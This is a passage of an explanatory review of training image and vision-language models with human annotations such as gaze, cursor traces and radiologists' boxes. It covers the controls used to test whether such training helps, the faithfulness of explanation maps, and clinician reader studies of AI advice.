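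*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced a test for this shortcut called VQA-CP, where CP stands for "changing priors". It redistributes the questions so that the common answers to each question type differ between training and testing. In the second version, VQA-CPv2, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in testing. Existing models scored much lower on VQA-CP than on the original split.

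### HINT and self-critical reasoning

Both methods start from a model called UpDn. An object detector picks out regions of the image, and the model combines their features with the question to score the possible answers. The explanation map lists each region's sensitivity, which is the sum of the gradients of an answer's score with respect to the region's features.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained these sensitivities to follow a human ranking. The ranking came from people who saw a blurred image and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. These records covered about 6% of the data. The explanation loss is

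ranking loss = Σ | α(r′) − α(r) |

where α is the sensitivity of the correct answer to a region, and the sum covers every pair of regions that the model ranks in the wrong order. Suppose people rank a banana first, a hand second and a table third, and the model's sensitivities are 1, 3 and 2. The banana should rank above both the hand and the table, so the loss is 2 + 1 = 3.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 from 39.5% to 46.7%, but training the model's attention weights on the same human data left it at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers can ignore the regions with high attention weights. When they hid image regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

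Wu and Mooney's self-critical reasoning (SCR) adds a penalty for wrong answers. A model that answers "hot dog" when a man is eating a banana may still be sensitive to the banana. SCR first makes the correct answer more sensitive to an important region than to any unimportant one. It then finds the wrong answers that outrank the correct one and reduces their sensitivity to the most influential important region. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 49.5% with regions taken from people's written explanations.

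Wu and Mooney also chose regions automatically by matching detected objects to nouns in the question and answer. These sets contained a little over half of the objects in the human-derived sets, yet accuracy reached 48.5%. Human explanations therefore accounted for at most about one percentage point of the nearly ten-point gain.

### The same gain from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with three kinds of wrong annotation. In the first, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so the model learned to be most sensitive to the regions people found least useful. In the second, they gave every region a random score and kept it throughout training. In the third, they drew new random scores for each pass through the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on VQA-CPv2, averaged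 over five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT, training data | HINT, test data | SCR, training data | SCR, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

If the gain had come from using the right regions, training on irrelevant ones should have removed it. Statistical tests found no significant difference between training on human annotations and training on wrong ones. Such tests cannot prove two methods equal, but the differences are at most 0.2 points, while the gains are eight or nine points.

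Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which means restraining a model so that it fits its training data less closely. Here it seems to weaken the model's tendency to give the most common training answer. Suppose that 80% of yes/no answers are "no" in training and 80% are "yes" in testing. A model that ignores the image and always answers "no" scores 80% in training and 20% in testing. If an extra loss term weakens this tendency until the model answers at random, the model scores 50% on both. Its test accuracy rises by 30 points even though it still ignores the image.

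To test this explanation, they built a regulariser that uses no regions at all. It adds a second loss that pushes the score of every possible answer towards zero, including the correct one. For the correct answer, the two losses together are

− ln p − λ · ln(1 − p)

where p is the model's score for that answer. The sum is smallest at p = 1/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1 the model does best by giving the correct answer a score of only 0.5. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

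The results for each type of question show where the gains came from:

| Training | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 41.1 | 12.0 | 47.2 |
| SCR, human regions | 70.3 | 11.5 | 48.0 |
| SCR, fixed random regions | 74.7 | 12.2 | 45.1 |
| Scores pushed to zero, 1% of questions | 69.8 | 11.3 | 47.8 |

Nearly all the improvement is in yes/no questions, where the most common answer switches between training and testing. Accuracy barely changed on counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects. Human regions beat random ones by 2.9 points on the "other" questions, a difference not visible in the overall averages. But the regulariser without regions did almost as well on those questions, so random regions may just have lowered accuracy there.

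Random regions raised test accuracy about as much as human ones, but the reason for the gain is less certain. Training accuracy fell by 6 points with the simple regulariser and by 14 with SCR on redrawn random regions, yet their test scores were almost the same, so the loss in training accuracy doesn't predict the gain. On the ordinary version of the dataset, where answer frequencies don't change between training and test, HINT and SCR with human regions both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small rise for HINT on that dataset, but they had continued training on all the questions, including those without human annotations.

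Human annotations improved alignment for HINT. The rank correlation between its sensitivities and human importance rose from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for random regions. But in 70% of its correct answers, the most influential region was not among the three that people found most relevant. Better alignment had no visible effect on overall accuracy under the changed answer frequencies.

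### Questions whose evidence was missing

A fair objection is that the experiments gave human annotations little chance to help. UpDn receives only what the object detector finds. If the detector misses a cow or labels it a horse, training UpDn to use that region cannot teach it to recognise cows.

In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) measured this problem on GQA, a dataset with detailed records of the objects in each photograph. Only about 30% of the training questions had all the relevant content in the model's input. Important regions are usually chosen by their overlap with the annotated location. This method marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the content also had to match.

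They described each object to the model by its name, attributes and position, and added or corrected missing content during training. They then tested on questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. The table gives percentage accuracy on those questions when answer frequencies had changed.

| Method | Usual training | Corrected content and regions |
|---|---|---|
| No region supervision | 55.9 | 62.5 |
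| Attention supervision | 55.3 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 68.8 |

With the corrections, every method, including the attention supervision that had failed in the HINT experiments, beat the model without region supervision. But correcting the content raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any region supervision, and HINT and SCR each added less than two points more. When Reich and Schultz kept the corrected content but chose regions by location alone, HINT's advantage fell from 1.6 points to 0.9 and SCR's from 1.8 to 1.4. More accurate regions therefore helped more, as the "right reasons" account predicts. However, the main comparison didn't include random regions, and this is a weaker control because the less accurate sets also contained relevant objects.

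On VQA-HAT, which uses the same kind of human attention records as HINT, the corrections brought no consistent benefit. Its image records cover only 80 types of object, compared with 1,702 in GQA, so the corrections were cruder. The objection therefore gives good reason to expect region supervision to help more under better conditions, but it doesn't show that the original gains on VQA-CPv2 came from better use of the image.

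Their other 2024 paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, gives another reason to doubt those gains. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36.2% of questions correctly without relying on the relevant regions and only 14.2% while relying on them, so a model can evidently do well on this test without using those regions. They built a harder test from GQA by changing the relevant object in the model's input, for example from a cat to a dog, and changing the correct answer to match. UpDn then answered only 3.7% of questions correctly without relying on the relevant regions.

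### Objectives that pass the control

In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) replaced the single alignment objective with four objectives. The model should answer correctly from the important regions alone, be unsure when given only unimportant regions, have low sensitivity to unimportant regions, and have sensitivities that match the human scores. The first two objectives change the input and check the answer, so making the map look better is not enough to satisfy them.

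The experiments used computer-generated scenes (CLEVR-XAI), GQA and VQA-HAT. The VQA-HAT experiments left out yes/no and counting questions, so a weaker preference for "no" could not explain a gain on that dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent under changed answer frequencies.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random regions hidden, no annotations | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
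| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human regions | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random regions | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS passes the control that HINT and SCR failed, but the gap between its last two rows exaggerates the value of the annotations. With random regions, VisFIS trains the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer and to be unsure about regions that do, so it is no surprise that accuracy falls below ordinary training. Against the better of the two methods that use no annotations, which is a fairer comparison, the gains are 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points. These are smaller but still good evidence that the human annotations helped.

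VisFIS didn't help by making the model's explanations look more human. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores was 0.29 after ordinary training and 0.23 with VisFIS. Training for alignment alone raised the correlation to 0.37, but its accuracy of 41.6% was lower than that of VisFIS. An explanation's agreement with the human scores predicted whether an individual answer was correct only when the explanation was faithful to the model, as tested by hiding or keeping regions.

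Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of "right reasons" could predict which models would stay accurate when answer frequencies changed. Ordinary test accuracy correlated at 0.86 with accuracy after the change, and adding measures of how models responded to important and unimportant regions did not improve the prediction. VisFIS therefore restores support for the general claim that human annotations can improve accuracy, but not for the claim that a better-aligned model will be more accurate on new data.

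### The missing control in medicine

A gain in accuracy supports the "right reasons" account only if wrong annotations fail to produce the same gain. Few medical studies have checked this. *Learning from the Right Regions* compared training with and without radiologists' boxes, but never with wrong boxes. *Learning To Focus* (2026), which trains attention on anatomical masks drawn by software, compared this method with no spatial supervision, with removing the background from images, and with a loss based on radiologists' masks. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) compared training on chest X-rays with and without records of radiologists' gaze. None of these comparisons can show whether a gain comes from the content of the annotations or from adding another loss.

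Two other recent studies came closer. *XGLASS* (2026) used gaze maps to guide a model that reads CT scans. The model's AUC was 0.781 with the maps, 0.778 when the researchers randomly shifted them by up to 16 pixels, and 0.768 without them. Flipping the maps left to right also had little effect, so the model evidently used them only as a rough guide to location. But the researchers altered the maps at test time, after training on the correct ones. *Rhamba* (2026) hid parts of brain scans during pretraining and used a properly matched random control, comparing anatomically chosen parts with the same number of random ones. Two of its three anatomical rules did significantly better than random selection, but the study didn't train explanation maps.

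The control matters most when training sets are small, because a model that overfits can benefit from almost any constraint. Wang and colleagues, for example, found gains from tumour outlines and boxes when training on a few labelled images per class. The outlines may well have taught the model where to look, but showing this would require training a version with wrong outlines.

In medicine, the wrong annotations used as a control need to be chosen carefully. Swapping boxes between patients would work for lung nodules, which can occur almost anywhere in the lungs. It would hardly change the target for an enlarged heart, because one patient's box would still cover most of another's heart. If models trained with the correct and swapped boxes were then equally accurate, that would show only that the boxes didn't have to be precise. A researcher would have to move the box off the heart altogether.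 Each model also needs its own search for the best loss weight, and a test on data where the suspected shortcut no longer works.

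## Radiologists' gaze and pointing as supervision for vision-language models

Drawing boxes and outlines is extra work for doctors. A radiologist has to look at an X-ray anyway, so a record of where the radiologist looked could supply an annotation mask with little extra work. In 2026, two research groups used such records to train vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. One group also trained a model without the records for comparison. The model trained with the records answered more accurately, but its heat maps were no more like the radiologists' attention.

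### From eye movements to training targets

The eye rests on one spot for a fraction of a second, called a fixation, and then jumps to the next. REFLACX, a public dataset, contains 3,032 recordings of fixations from five radiologists who dictated their findings while reading 2,616 chest X-rays. Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, turned these recordings into training targets for a model called Gaze-X:

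1. Find each moment when the radiologist mentions an abnormality, and keep the fixations from the 2.5 seconds before it, since people speak a little after they look.
2. Place a soft-edged spot of heat on each fixation and add the spots up.
3. Group the heat into clusters, and record each cluster's centre and a box around its hottest fifth.
4. Put the clusters in the order in which the radiologist viewed them.

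The heat in step 2 has the form

heat(x, y) = Σᵢ exp[ −(x − xᵢ)² / 2σₓ² − (y − yᵢ)² / 2σᵧ² ]

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the position of fixation i, and the widths σₓ and σᵧ each correspond to one degree of the radiologist's field of view. The targets are therefore broader than a tight box around a lesion.

*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) recorded cursor movements instead of using eye trackers. In the study, 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries explained their reasoning aloud while dragging a cursor over the areas they were considering. The project grew so large because it ran in an ordinary web browser. It produced 103,592 spoken explanations of 50,312 chest X-rays, with 6.6 million cursor positions linked to the words. A typical explanation had 117 words and 66 positions.

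A cursor trace shows what someone chose to point at, while an eye recording includes a lot of unconscious scanning, so a cursor trace isn't just a cheaper substitute for an eye recording.

### Where doctors look and what they use

Both kinds of record can include places with no sign of disease. Suppose a radiologist looks at the base of the left lung, checks the right side for comparison, glances at the heart and says "left effusion". If this all happens within 2.5 seconds, all three places are included in the target for "effusion". The healthy right side may well have helped with the diagnosis and the heart may not have, but nothing in the recording shows which places did.

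Gaze data can also miss evidence. Moradizeyveh, Hanif and colleagues (2025) note in *Eye-Guided Multimodal Fusion* that experienced clinicians quickly form an impression of the whole image and take in a wider area than novices do. They can therefore use a sign without looking straight at it. Some of their evidence isn't in the image. When the patient's history or similar context was available, 54.9% of the explanations in CheXthought mentioned it.

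Even when doctors look at the right place, they may draw the wrong conclusion. Sharma and colleagues compared explanations in which the cursor reached a finding within its first four positions with those in which it arrived later. For pneumothorax, the early explanations agreed with the original radiology report in 39.7% of cases and the later ones in 72.4%. Five other findings showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The two groups may have had different images, and the reference was a single radiologist's report, so the comparison doesn't show that looking early causes mistakes, but early attention to a finding seems to have been a poor sign that the reading would be right.

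Some CheXthought annotators may have pointed to a finding because the original report mentioned it. The software let them open the report after about two minutes of independent reading, and they typically spent 5.3 minutes on an explanation.

### Gaze in earlier classifiers

*Eye Tracking-Enhanced Deep Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 studies that combined eye tracking with neural networks. Some penalised a classifier when its attention differed from the radiologist's gaze, much as other researchers had done with boxes. Others used gaze to decide how to alter training images. One group predicted where a radiologist would look on knee X-rays and avoided alterations that would destroy those areas, and accuracy at grading arthritis rose from 55.3% to 58.8%. In a study of vaginal infections, adding experts' gaze to a detection network reduced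 false alarms.

Duan and colleagues could not pool the studies' results because the studies differed too much. They conclude that gaze helps, especially when labelled images are scarce. A comparison with wrong gaze records also matters most in that setting.

Gaze can also be an input to the model. Moradizeyveh and colleagues stack the radiologist's gaze heat map on top of the X-ray and give both to a classifier, so a radiologist has to look at every new image before the model can diagnose it. Agreement between the model's Grad-CAM maps and the expert's regions is also less impressive, because the classifier already had a map of the expert's attention. The researchers present the model's robustness to misaligned gaze maps as a strength, but it could equally mean that the model made little use of exactly where the radiologist had looked. That seemed to be the case when the XGLASS researchers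 shifted gaze maps on CT scans.

### Training with and without the traces

Sharma and colleagues trained four versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on the same images. One version learned from ordinary radiology reports, one from reasoning written by GPT 5.2, one from the radiologists' spoken reasoning, and one from the spoken reasoning together with the cursor positions. They supplied the cursor positions as coordinates, and they describe no explanation loss on the model's internal maps.

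They then tested the models on two outside collections, using 300 X-rays from NIH and 300 from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. Half of the images in each set were normal. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Both sets | NIH | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 40.3 | 51.0 | 29.7 |
| Reasoning written by GPT 5.2 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 21.7 |
| Radiology reports | 50.5 | 57.7 | 43.3 |
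| Spoken reasoning | 52.3 | 64.3 | 40.3 |
| Spoken reasoning and cursor positions | 62.7 | 66.3 | 59.0 |

Adding the cursor positions raised accuracy by 10.4 points, which was statistically significant. Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5, which had not trained on CheXthought, scored 58.5%, not significantly different from the best model's 62.7%.

Nearly all of the gain came from MIMIC-CXR, and most of that came from normal images. The model trained with cursor positions got about 62 more of the 600 images right than the one trained on speech alone. About 50 of these were normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy on normal images rose from 35.3% to 68.7%. So the main effect was that the model reported disease in fewer healthy patients at one hospital. That would be valuable in practice, but it isn't what one would expect if the traces had mainly taught the model where to find lesions.

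Results for individual diseases were mixed. Detection of atelectasis rose from 38% to 81% on NIH images and from 38% to 65% on MIMIC-CXR. Detection of pneumonia rose from 12% to 28% on NIH images but fell from 40% to 4% on MIMIC-CXR. Each figure is based on only about 25 images.

The experiment also did not include a model trained on random cursor positions or on positions from another patient's X-ray, so the gain may not have depended on the positions being right. HINT and SCR failed this kind of control in visual question answering. The traces affected more than localisation. When the researchers lowered the resolution of the test images, the model trained with traces recognised the poor quality in 90% of cases, compared with 30% for the model trained without them.

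A separate experiment, which involved no training, did test random positions. Two existing models were given a written list of positions as a hint, either from radiologists' search paths or chosen at random. Among diseased images where Qwen3-VL had found nothing correct, it recovered 70% with one type of expert path and 12% with random positions. For MedGemma 1.5, the figures were 76% and 41%. Correct positions evidently mattered, but a radiologist's path that stays close to the lesion could give away the answer. Narrow paths, which cover little of the image, helped most overall, although the radiologists who searched this way agreed least often with the original reports.

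### Better answers and less human-like maps

Sharma and colleagues next computed Grad-CAM maps for 300 new images and correlated them with the radiologists' traces. The average correlation was 0.083 for the model trained on speech alone and −0.004 for the model trained on both speech and cursor positions. Alignment improved for atelectasis and consolidation but fell for five other findings, including pneumothorax and an enlarged heart.

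The correlation fell from 0.083, which was already very low, to about zero. Even at 0.083, one map accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other, so neither model had human-like maps. Surprisingly, training on millions of cursor positions did not change this.

To see what the models relied on, the researchers blacked out the region where each finding should be visible and counted how often the model still reported it. The rate was 4% with the cursor positions and 6% without them, a difference that was not significant. It was 19.6% for the original Qwen model and 47.4% for MedGemma 1.5. On this test, the radiologists' reasoning seems to have made the model depend more on the relevant region, and there is no good evidence that the cursor positions added to this.

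The test has two weaknesses. For both models trained on the radiologists' reasoning, the rates for single findings are all multiples of ten, so there may have been only about ten cases of each, too few to detect a modest difference. The researchers also don't report a test with a black rectangle of the same size over a different part of the image. Suppose a model reports effusion in 60 of 100 intact images and in 3 when the effusion is hidden. If it still reports effusion in 55 when the rectangle covers a shoulder instead, it relies on the region with the effusion. If it reports effusion in only 5, the rectangle itself is disrupting its answers.

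The researchers also asked for an interpretation without supplying any X-ray. Every model described abnormalities every time, which suggests that they may rely too much on language.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the traces changed the model's behaviour without making it search the image as a human would. They may be right. A model doesn't have to gather evidence from the same places as a radiologist, and this one might have learned from the traces when to call an X-ray normal, which doesn't require a lesion map.

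But this conclusion assumes that Grad-CAM shows where the model gets its evidence, and another of their results suggests that it may not. Three radiologists rated from 1 to 5 how accurately the models described the location of findings in words. With the cursor positions, the score rose from 4.00 to 4.33 on NIH images and from 3.84 to 4.26 on MIMIC-CXR. The model's descriptions of location had improved, but its Grad-CAM maps did not reflect this.

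### Do these maps show what the model uses?

Heat maps are harder to define for a vision-language model than for a classifier, which has a single score per disease to explain. A vision-language model generates one word at a time, and each word depends on the image, the question and the words already written. Whoever makes the heat map has to choose which word and which layers to explain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested attention maps from several medical and general models, none of which they describe as trained on gaze. For MedGemma, they averaged the attention from the last word of the input to each of 256 image patches, kept the highest tenth of patches, and measured their overlap with boxes drawn by radiologists on 637 X-rays from PadChest. The overlap score was 0.037 for the true boxes, 0.042 for boxes shifted to one side, 0.048 for random boxes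 of varying size and 0.052 for random boxes far away. The margin of error on the first score includes the second, so the true boxes were not clearly worse than the shifted ones, but they were no better.

This could still have been a good map of a bad model, if MedGemma really did rely on the wrong places. To check, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered each patch in turn with grey and recorded the effect on the answer:

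effect of a patch = margin on the intact image − margin with the patch covered

The margin is how much higher the model scores its answer than the alternative. If the margin is 2.0 on the intact image and 1.5 with one patch covered, that patch has an effect of 0.5. The effects of all the patches form a second map, which shows what the answer depends on. The table gives the rank correlation between this map and the attention map, and the share of each map that falls inside the radiologists' boxes.

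| Model | Correlation | Attention in box | Effect in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | −0.098 | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| MedGemma, fine-tuned in all layers | −0.168 | 0.091 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.117 | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 0.066 | 0.005 |

Three of the four correlations are slightly negative, but they would be strongly positive if attention showed what the models used. MedGemma relied on the boxed regions more than its attention suggested, and Qwen3-VL much less. LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it hardly used the image, giving the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time.

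Other ways of making the map did no better. Maps from integrated gradients and two other attention-based methods also correlated negatively with the size of the effect in all three versions of MedGemma, and the correlation for Winsor-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, was close to zero. On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for attention were slightly positive, at about 0.06. These maps therefore seem to have almost no consistent relation to what the answer depends on, and a negative relation isn't well established.

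Covering one patch at a time can make the effect map understate how much a whole region matters, because a large effusion spans many patches and the model may still recognise it when one is missing. Sadanandan and Behzadan avoided this problem with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model whose attention they couldn't extract. They covered the radiologist's entire box and compared the result with covering a random region of the same size, a control the CheXthought experiment lacked. On VinDr-CXR, covering the true box lowered the margin by 0.568 more than covering the random region. On PadChest, the difference was 0.038, too small to distinguish from zero. So a medical vision-language model can rely on the right region, at least on some data.

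The contrast with ordinary classifiers is weaker than the researchers suggest. They included two classifiers trained on chest X-rays to show that the tests can detect a good map, and they stress that no vision-language model put more than 22% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines. But the best of those models reached 21.4%, and one of the classifiers reached only 20.9%. That classifier's hit rate was 12.5 points above the rate for mismatched maps, and the margin was 12.0 points for one of the fine-tuned MedGemma models using plain attention. The case against the maps therefore rests mainly on the patch-covering test, and the researchers don't report the correlation from that test for the classifiers.

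Even so, these results make it more likely that the Grad-CAM comparison in CheXthought is weak evidence of how either model reads an X-ray. The Qwen3-VL model in the table is the same size and from the same family as the one Sharma and colleagues trained, but it is a different version, and the table uses attention instead of Grad-CAM. Researchers could settle the question by covering patches of the X-rays given to the two CheXthought models and comparing the resulting effect maps with the radiologists' traces.

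### Gaze-X

Gaze-X puts gaze much closer to the centre of training. Lee and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL, a general vision-language model, and trained it on 2,442 of the REFLACX recordings, keeping 590 for testing. The model learned three tasks:

- Given a written finding, predict the centre and box of each gaze cluster that belongs to it.
- Given a video of the clusters appearing in order on the X-ray, produce the matching finding or report.
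- Given the same video with its frames shuffled, restore the order.

The second and third tasks use the order of the radiologists' gaze, which a single heat map doesn't record. Removing either task hurt performance more than removing the first.

The model learned to imitate the radiologists well. Given a written finding, it predicted clusters whose horizontal and vertical positions both had a correlation of 0.63 with the real ones. The figures were 0.44 and 0.37 for a version of Qwen2-VL trained only on boxes drawn from the gaze data. When the researchers turned the predicted clusters into heat maps, their average similarity to the radiologists' maps was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity between one radiologist's maps and another's was above 0.90.

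The last comparison is less impressive than it sounds. The radiologists spent most of their time looking at the middle of the chest whatever the disease, so broad maps from two different patients might also be very similar. Comparing each predicted map with a map from a different patient would provide a useful baseline. Some X-rays may also have appeared in both training and testing, because the researchers drew part of the test set at random from recordings in which several radiologists had read the same X-ray.

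Gaze-X also did well on medical tasks. It answered 65.1% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, the best result among the models compared, and its written reports scored higher than the other models' on several measures of clinical accuracy. On test cases that several radiologists had read, it missed 27% of the findings that most of them had reported. The radiologists missed 20% on average, though each one's own report counted toward that majority.

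It is unclear how much the gaze contributed to these results. The versions with a task removed show that the tasks helped, but each task also gave the model extra practice at connecting X-rays with medical text. Training on gaze from the wrong patients would separate the effect of the gaze from the effect of the practice. For the third task, the researchers could teach the model an arbitrary order and see whether the reports get worse.

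The article describes no test of whether Gaze-X relies on the regions it marks. Lee and colleagues say that linking each finding to a region lets clinicians check whether a conclusion has appropriate visual evidence. But the regions are part of the model's output, just like the words. Gaze-X could report an effusion because of a shortcut and then correctly predict where radiologists look for effusions. Checking that region might help a clinician catch a false alarm, which is useful, but it wouldn't show why the model reported the effusion. Lee and colleagues leave the effect on radiologists' error rates to future studies.

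### When looking decides what the model receives

With microscope slides, where experts look is more closely tied to what they use to make a diagnosis. A whole slide can contain billions of pixels, too many to examine at full detail, so a pathologist scans it at low magnification and zooms in on suspicious areas. *Pathology-CoT* (2025) recorded how experts moved around slides and used the recordings to build a system that chooses which areas to examine when looking for cancer that has spread. Zhi Huang of the University of Pennsylvania, who led that work, is also an author of a July 2026 *Nature* study on the same idea, described in Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists may be better at spotting cancer* (2026).

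Such a system records where the model looks as it makes the diagnosis, rather than producing a picture afterwards. If the model receives only the areas it has chosen, an area it never opened can't have affected the diagnosis, except through the low-magnification overview. Restricting the input this way resembles masking the input image, which protected bird classifiers from misleading backgrounds much better than masking late features did. The record still doesn't show which part of an opened area the model used, or whether it would have given the same answer without it.

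## How clinicians respond to explanation maps and what they should ask for

Several groups have tested how explanation maps affect clinicians' decisions, mostly with post-hoc maps from ordinary models or with boxes that people drew to look like AI output. One melanoma experiment used a model trained with an explanation loss. The others are still relevant because they show how clinicians respond to a highlighted region, however it was produced.

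### A biased model whose maps gave it away

A team led by the University of Michigan tested whether explanation maps protect clinicians from a bad model. In the study, 457 clinicians who treat hospital patients in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others with predictions from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

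Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet showing clinicians these explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the maps may have given some protection, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave more than a third of the loss.

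Sarah Jabbour, who led the research, says in the University of Michigan article that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. This is hard because heat over a rib could mean that the model is using bone density, or it could be a loosely placed mark on the lung behind the rib.

### Boxes that made physicians agree faster

In a 2022 experiment, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that supposedly explained the advice. The others saw a typical example of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's X-ray. Expert radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so when the advice was right, the boxes resembled what an explanation loss is meant to produce.

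When the advice was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with boxes and 85.3% accurate with example images. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with boxes and 26.1% accurate with example images, a difference too small to tell the two apart. Physicians also accepted the advice faster with boxes, whether or not it was correct. The researchers describe this as reliance without verification. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes were better than a prediction alone.

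Wrong advice can mislead specialists even without an explanation map. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A map meant to make AI safer therefore has to counteract a strong tendency to follow the AI's suggestions.

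### When a poor map is useful

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied how the quality of an explanation interacts with the quality of the advice. They asked 85 doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays to judge 80 images each. An AI system suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images with the suggestion alone, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Three radiologists had rated how clinically correct each explanation was, whether or not the suggestion was right.

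Averaged over all the images, the four conditions did not differ significantly. But a good map made people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion, and a poor map made them more likely to reject a right one. In these two situations, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with a map than with the suggestion alone.

Maps combined with text raised accuracy when a good map supported a correct suggestion or a poor map exposed a wrong one. The gain was 6.3 points according to one passage of the paper and 4.3 according to another. Maps alone did 4.5 points worse than the combination, so they raised accuracy by at most about two points.

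Explanation losses could therefore make false alarms harder for doctors to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary model's maps look odd on 40 of 100 false alarms, and that training reduces this to 10. A doctor who rejects every finding with an odd map would catch 40 false alarms before the training and only 10 after it, even though the maps would look better. Kayser and colleagues did not test a map-trained model, so their study does not show that this happens. Most of the alignment scores in the training studies could not detect it, because they cover only images that contain the disease.

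Clinicians' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Participants ranked written explanations first and maps last. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all the models had the same accuracy. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with maps.

### Skin photographs and the cost of wrong advice

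*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared showing people a prediction alone with showing it alongside a Grad-CAM map, similar images or text from a language model. In the study, 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, and 153 primary care physicians had to name skin diseases from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

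For each member of the public, the AI was right on ten images and wrong on two. The table gives the change in participants' accuracy in percentage points.

| What they saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The map made little difference in either direction, while the text made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

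The last column is a weighted average of the other two. For the map, it is (10 × 9.5 − 2 × 15.3) / 12, or 5.4, which matches the reported 5.5 apart from rounding. The benefit depends on how often the AI is right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right on only 60% of images, they would lose 0.4 points (0.6 × 9.5 − 0.4 × 15.3). Almost any explanation can look helpful in a reader study if the model is unusually accurate.

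The physicians had a much harder task. Without AI, their first choice was right in 11.5% of cases. AI raised this by 21.5 points, with a gain of 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 with text. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction, but the difference between the two gains was not significant (p = 0.27).

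Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because it hardly changed their accuracy. But the change may have been small partly because their accuracy was already low. A physician who would have named the wrong disease anyway can't become less accurate by following a wrong suggestion.

Their measure of deference has the same problem. It counts people as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two images that the AI got wrong has a 78% chance of getting both wrong. Most physicians who completely ignored the AI could therefore count as deferential. But medical students relied on the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which is some evidence that experience helps.

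### Brain scans where annotations helped

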